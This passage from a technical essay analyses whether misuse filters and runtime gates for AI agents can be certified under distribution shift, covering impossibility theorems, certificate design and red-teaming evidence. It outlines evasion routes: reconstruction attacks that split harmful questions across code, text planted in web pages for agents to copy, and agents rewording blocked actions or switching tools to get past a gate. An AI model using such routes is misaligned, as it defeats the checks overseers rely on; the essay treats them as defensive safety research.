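The error limit also guarantees little about rare harmful prompts. With labels of 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5, each wrong verdict adds at least 0.25 to the total squared error, so a root-mean-square error of 0.2 allows up to 0.04/0.25 = 16% of verdicts to be wrong. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the filter could miss all of them and still meet the limit.

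The theorems place no conditions on the new inputs, but they do restrict the training inputs, which must be vectors with few extreme values. They cover networks of any fixed depth whose nonlinear steps have a limited slope. For one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded inputs, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features and the required precision. For deeper networks with t layers and k units in the first one, it can grow as

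2^( k^1.5 · 2^(t−1) / ε ),

ignoring constants and logarithms. With 12 layers, 768 units and ε = 0.1, this is about 2 to the power of 436 million. The algorithm also trains its own model by fitting polynomials, so it cannot certify a filter that a developer has already built.

### Gates for agents that use tools

An AI agent that sends emails or makes payments needs a check before each action, because many cannot be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* develops a theory of such checks, called runtime gates. Software can enforce some policies exactly, such as a daily limit on payments to one recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. But a policy against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients needs a judge that reads the email, and the judge can be wrong.

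For a policy of this kind, the operator uses known violations to calibrate the threshold on the judge's score, as a filter's operator uses harmful prompts. The guarantee limits the average chance that a violation gets through, provided that violations after deployment are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. With too few known violations, the only valid threshold may be one that blocks everything. The guarantee applies to one violation at a time. If an agent attempts ten violations and each has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%.

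The gate can break exchangeability. An agent whose email is blocked may reword it or try another tool, so its later proposals differ from any that the operator collected without a gate. *What Can Be Enforced?* shows that data from ungated agents may not be enough to find the best achievable balance between misses and wrongly blocked actions. The operator needs either a model of how the agent responds to being blocked or data from new runs with the gate in place.

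Attackers can also change the judge's input, for example by planting text in a web page that the agent copies into an email. Calibration on ordinary violations does not cover this, so the gate needs a safety margin. Suppose an attacker can lower a violation's score by at most 0.1. A gate that blocked actions scoring above 0.6 then has to block those above 0.5 to keep its guarantee. If 3% of permitted actions score between 0.5 and 0.6, the gate now blocks those as well. If the judge is a deep network, someone still has to prove the 0.1 limit.

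## What could a certificate for a misuse filter state, and how would it be tested?

A certificate could state a maximum miss rate for a particular filter on one category of harm, provided that the traffic stays within a specified set of shifts. Nobody can prove such a limit for every possible shift. Results from 2010, 2025 and 2026 show why, although each depends on assumptions that real filters only partly meet.

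### Learning without labels from the new traffic

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a developer who has labeled examples of the old traffic but only unlabeled examples of the new. Earlier work showed that the developer can learn an accurate classifier for the new traffic if the old and new inputs look alike to simple classifiers and some classifier in the chosen class does well on both. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if either condition fails, there may be no guarantee, even when the labeling rule stays the same. For any learning method, they construct a case in which the method has at least a 50% chance of misclassifying at least half of the new inputs.

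Suppose, as an artificial example, that the old prompts are all harmless and have an even number of words, from 2 to 1,000, while the new prompts have an odd number, from 1 to 999. The share of prompts in any range of lengths differs by at most 0.2 percentage points between old and new traffic, so a classifier that uses cutoffs on length can hardly tell them apart. But the new prompts could be all harmful or all harmless, and the developer would have the same data in both cases. Any filter's error rates on the new prompts in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

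This does not contradict the earlier certificates based on total variation distance. That distance accounts for every possible set of prompts, including the set of odd-length ones, so in this example it is 1 and the certificate is vacuous.

Reweighting the old examples to resemble the new traffic does not solve the problem either. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same labeled data and unlabeled new inputs. With enough data, reweighting lowers the error from about 100% to about zero in one task and raises it from about zero to about 100% in the other. The tasks differ only in the labels of the new inputs, which the developer doesn't have.

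The theorem therefore assumes that the developer has no labels from the new traffic and that any labeling rule is possible. Before launch, developers have no labels for attacks that nobody has invented yet. After launch, they can label some of the new prompts, and *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how to choose the best combination of old and new labeled data for training. Real labels are also far from arbitrary, since a request for malware is still harmful when translated into French. A filter may do well on a new kind of prompt, as Google's selected probe did on long prompts, but its developers cannot prove in advance that it will.

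Stronger assumptions help only partly. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even with these assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of them can be unlabeled.

### Filters that compute less than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. Given any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make this model produce harmful outputs, and no filter much faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

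If such a filter flags 0.1% of innocent prompts, it also flags only about 0.1% of the adversarial ones. Monitoring would not help, because no similarly fast test could detect the change in traffic.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Assumptions of this kind are common in cryptography. The proof also assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model and cannot see inside it. Many real filters do use far less computation than the model they protect. But a probe reads the model's activations, so it benefits from computation the model has already done and seems to fall outside the theorem.

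The theorem also requires a model that finds and follows hidden instructions, and Ball and colleagues concede that the behavior of the model they construct may be contrived. They argue that flaws that once looked contrived have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts. Such cases justify caution, but they don't show that today's models behave like the one in the proof.

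The closest practical example may be the "reconstruction attacks" that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. An attacker splits a harmful question among several functions in code and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. A filter that reads only the prompt may not recognize the pieces. However, hiding a request this way also makes the model less capable, which does not happen in the theorem. Two attacks that split up requests and disguised the answers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

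Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's outputs, even filters with more computing time than the model. Here they assume that harmfulness itself is hard to compute from the output. This might be true of a long business plan with a hidden purpose, but graders can usually recognize instructions for making a weapon.

### Promising zero misses

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies gates that accept or reject changes to an AI system's own parameters. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features a classifier uses, the classifier must reject every safe change to avoid accepting any unsafe one.

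Scrivens also calculates how many safe changes a gate must reject in order to accept almost no unsafe ones. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts one in a million unsafe changes can then accept only about 87 in a million safe ones.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many harmless prompts a prompt filter would flag. If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.996 corresponds to a separation of about 3.75 standard deviations. The filter would then flag about 8% of harmless prompts at a 1% miss rate, 25% at a 0.1% miss rate, and 84% at a miss rate of one in a million.

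The critical assumption is that harmless and harmful inputs overlap. Scrivens assumes continuous parameters and warns that the results may not apply to discrete ones, so they do not transfer directly to prompts, which are discrete. If the policy defines harm by the text alone, each prompt has one correct label and a perfect filter could exist in principle. But if harm depends on who is asking, a filter that reads only the text cannot distinguish a nurse's harmless request from a poisoner's harmful one when both use the same words.

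Scrivens proposes avoiding the limit with a verifier that accepts any change within a proven safe distance of a safe starting point. But this verifier is also a yes-or-no rule. It works because no change within that distance is unsafe, so the overlap assumption fails for the parameters it checks. In the GPT-2 experiment, all 50 changes tested within that distance were safe, but "safe" meant only that the model still predicted text well, and Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant instead of proving it.

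### The fields of a certificate

A usable certificate has to be limited to a specific filter and specific traffic. The table shows a certificate for the running example, with invented details where the example has none.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm category | Requests that the operator's misuse policy forbids |
| Policy version | Version 3, with its grading instructions |
| Filter | Release 2.1, used with one named version of the language model |
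| Threshold | 0.62, fixed before the test |
| False-alarm rate | At most 0.41% on ordinary traffic (30 flags in 10,000 harmless prompts) |
| Reference data | 3,000 independently drawn harmful prompts, of which the filter missed 20 |
| Set of shifts | Up to 4% of harmful prompts may be of any new kind, while the rest follow the reference distribution |
| Bound | A miss rate of at most 5% |
| Confidence | 95% for each of the two error rates |
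| Expiry | After 30 days, or on any change to the policy, filter, model or threshold |

The 4% comes from applying the contamination bound to the 0.97% limit on familiar prompts. Solving (1 − a) × 0.97% + a = 5% gives a ≈ 4.1%. Even if the filter had missed none of the 3,000 prompts, the operator could tolerate only 4.9% new traffic.

The limit on the false-alarm rate prevents a filter that flags everything from getting the best certificate. This limit applies only to traffic like the 10,000 harmless prompts, so it would need its own set of shifts if harmless traffic could also change. Each error rate has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, so both limits hold with at least 90% confidence.

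The set of shifts also limits how much the mix of familiar prompts can change. If weapons prompts grew from a tenth to half of the harmful traffic, 44% of that traffic would count as new under the contamination model. An operator who expects such a change could instead use separate miss-rate bounds of 6.9% for weapons prompts and 0.6% for the others. An equal mix has a miss rate of at most 3.75%, which allows only 1.3% wholly new traffic within the 5% limit.

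The operator could also add edits to the set by running the filter inside erase-and-check. The limit on familiar prompts would then extend to versions with up to 20 added tokens, but the operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate again.

A certificate of this kind could be part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. This rests on other claims, including that the test requests are representative, that the red-teamers are on average more competent than novice attackers, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A bound on the miss rate would support only some of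 this argument, because it does not limit how much harm a miss can lead to.

The safety case also suggests a way to choose the expiry date. Clymer and colleagues require a forecast that holds for at least a month because they assume that the developer can notice and correct a growing risk within that time. They describe the month as an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer would need. A certificate should likewise last at least as long as the operator needs to respond.

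### Users who adapt

Thirty days may be too long for a certificate to last once users start looking for prompts that get past the filter. Suppose that each day 1% of the remaining familiar harmful traffic switches to a new kind that the filter always misses. The new kind exceeds 4.1% of harmful traffic on the fifth day. After 30 days it makes up 26%, and the overall miss rate could be as high as 27%. For the certificate to last 30 days, no more than about 0.14% of the remaining familiar traffic could switch each day.

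The filter affects this rate because users whose prompts it blocks have a reason to try something else. A limit on new traffic based on months without a filter may therefore be too low. Part of the certificate can still hold when users adapt. For example, the erase-and-check guarantee holds even if users choose their 20 tokens after studying the filter.

Users can also try again after a refusal. If the filter misses 5% of harmful prompts and attempts are independent, a user has about a 23% chance of getting at least one through, even if the operator closes each account after five flagged prompts. An operator who wants to limit the number of successful users, and not just successful prompts, therefore has to include the number of attempts in the certificate.

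Clymer and colleagues measure the effort an attack takes instead of the miss rate. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they have obtained after each hour of work. Accounts stay open during the test, but the developer adds time to a red-teamer's total for each ban that would have occurred. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer then combines the results with estimates of how much time novices would spend on an attack and how likely they would be to succeed.

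Testing the filter with red-teamers accounts for adaptation, because they learn from each refusal. But the result depends on who the red-teamers are, and it relies on expert estimates rather than a mathematical limit on the distribution shift.

### Leaving out whole families

Before launch, developers can simulate new kinds of traffic by holding out whole families of prompts. They sort the harmful prompts into families, for example by language, attack method or source, and keep all versions of the same prompt in one family. For each family, they train the filter and set its threshold using only the other families, then test it on the family they held out.

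Fomin used datasets as the families. In tests on four language models, random splits gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than leaving out one dataset at a time. Fomin also considered leaving out entire categories of attack. This is probably the more relevant test for a certificate that allows new kinds of prompt, because leaving out one dataset may keep similar attacks in the training data.

Developers have to settle the filter's design before looking at the test results. Fomin found that the best place to read the model's activations varied between datasets. On one dataset, a probe was 65% accurate when it read the last token before the model's answer and 43% accurate when it read the last token of the user's message. On another, the figures were 29% and 71%. A developer who picked the better position for each dataset after seeing the results would overstate how well the filter handles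 new data.

The same tests can help explain a failure. Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset at a time was left out of training. Across the models tested, between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts whose weight depended on particular datasets. An operator could use this comparison to find which families a filter relies on.

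Developers can then mix each left-out family into familiar traffic and compare the actual miss rate with the certified limit. The table shows this comparison for a filter that misses 0.67% of familiar prompts. The miss rates for new families come from different tests of Google's probes.

| Miss rate on the new family | Miss rate when it makes up 4% of harmful traffic | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|
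| 3% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 26% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 99% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Such mixtures test how loose the limit is, but they are unlikely to break it, because it assumes that the filter misses every new prompt. If an operator instead assumed that the filter would catch at least half of any new kind of prompt, the 5% limit would allow up to 8.2% of traffic to be new. Tests on left-out families could make this assumption more plausible, but the certificate would still have to list it.

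Certificates based on distance need a different test. When a family consists of reworded versions of known prompts, developers can measure the distance between each prompt and its reworded version. The average is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two samples, so developers can calculate the certified loss at that radius and compare it with the actual loss. If the actual loss is higher, the calculation contains an error or relies on a false assumption, such as a Lipschitz constant that is too small. For families with no prompts in common, total variation and Hellinger distance are always 1, so the certificate can't be tested unless developers mix the families.

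Every model update requires a new test, since an update can change the activations that a probe reads. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, so a certificate for one fixed filter would last only a day. Testing 30 daily versions on the same 3,000 prompts would raise the upper limit on the miss rate for a version with 20 misses to about 1.2%, just as choosing among candidate filters does. Once the developer trains on the missed prompts, it needs new ones for testing.

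### What would refute the certificate?

After launch, the operator can test the certificate on a random sample of real harmful prompts. The sample has to include prompts that the filter passed, because the misses are among them. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, graders would have to read about 500,000 random prompts to find 500 harmful ones. A second filter could select candidates to reduce this work, but the sample would then leave out prompts that both filters miss.

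Suppose the graders find 500 harmful prompts, of which the filter missed 40, or 8%. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing at least 40 misses would be about 0.3%, so the miss rate has almost certainly exceeded the 5% limit. Whether this refutes the certificate depends on which prompts the filter missed.

| Prompts of a new kind | Misses among them | Misses among familiar prompts | Conclusion |
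|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 500 | 36 | 4 of 450 (0.9%) | The shift was outside the stated set |
| 5 of 500 | 5 | 35 of 495 (7.1%) | The certificate was wrong |

In the first case, new prompts made up 10% of the harmful traffic, above the assumed maximum of 4%. The limit on missed familiar prompts may still be correct, but the operator misjudged how much the traffic would change. In the second case, new prompts stayed within the 4% limit, but the filter missed familiar prompts far more often than the certificate allowed. Perhaps the 3,000 test prompts were near-copies of one another, the graders had changed their standards, or someone had altered the filter.

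This distinction works only if the operator defines "new" before launch. Otherwise, anyone could defend the certificate by calling each missed prompt a new kind of attack. Graders should assign each prompt to a family before they learn whether the filter flagged it. The operator should also check whether the mix of known families has changed, since a large change puts the traffic outside the stated set too.

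A filter can have a low miss rate on traffic its certificate does not cover, so a low miss rate does not always confirm the certificate. For example, if a tenth of the harmful prompts were new and the filter happened to catch them all, the overall miss rate could stay below 5%.

### The evidence that developers publish

Anthropic's January 2026 report on *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives measured rates of refusals and successful attacks, but no bound under distribution shift. It compares four systems by how many high-risk vulnerabilities red-teamers found.

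| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system with separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Single filter that reads answers together with prompts | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Finished system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

We can turn the last row into a bound if we treat the attempts as independent. With 95% confidence, the finished system has at most 0.024 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, or about one for every 366 hours of red-teaming. But red-teamers build on their earlier attempts, so the attempts are not independent. The bound would also apply only to attackers whose skills, tools and incentives are similar to the red-teamers'.

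Some of the other results would need fresh test data to support a certificate. When Cunningham and colleagues combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. This probably made little difference for their best combination, since equal weights did almost as well, but the binomial bound holds only if developers fix the weights before testing.

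Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also relies on red-teaming for models with dangerous capabilities. It says that current methods can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to access, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins et al., May 2026) says that safety claims for filters of this kind, including Anthropic's, rest only on red-teaming results.
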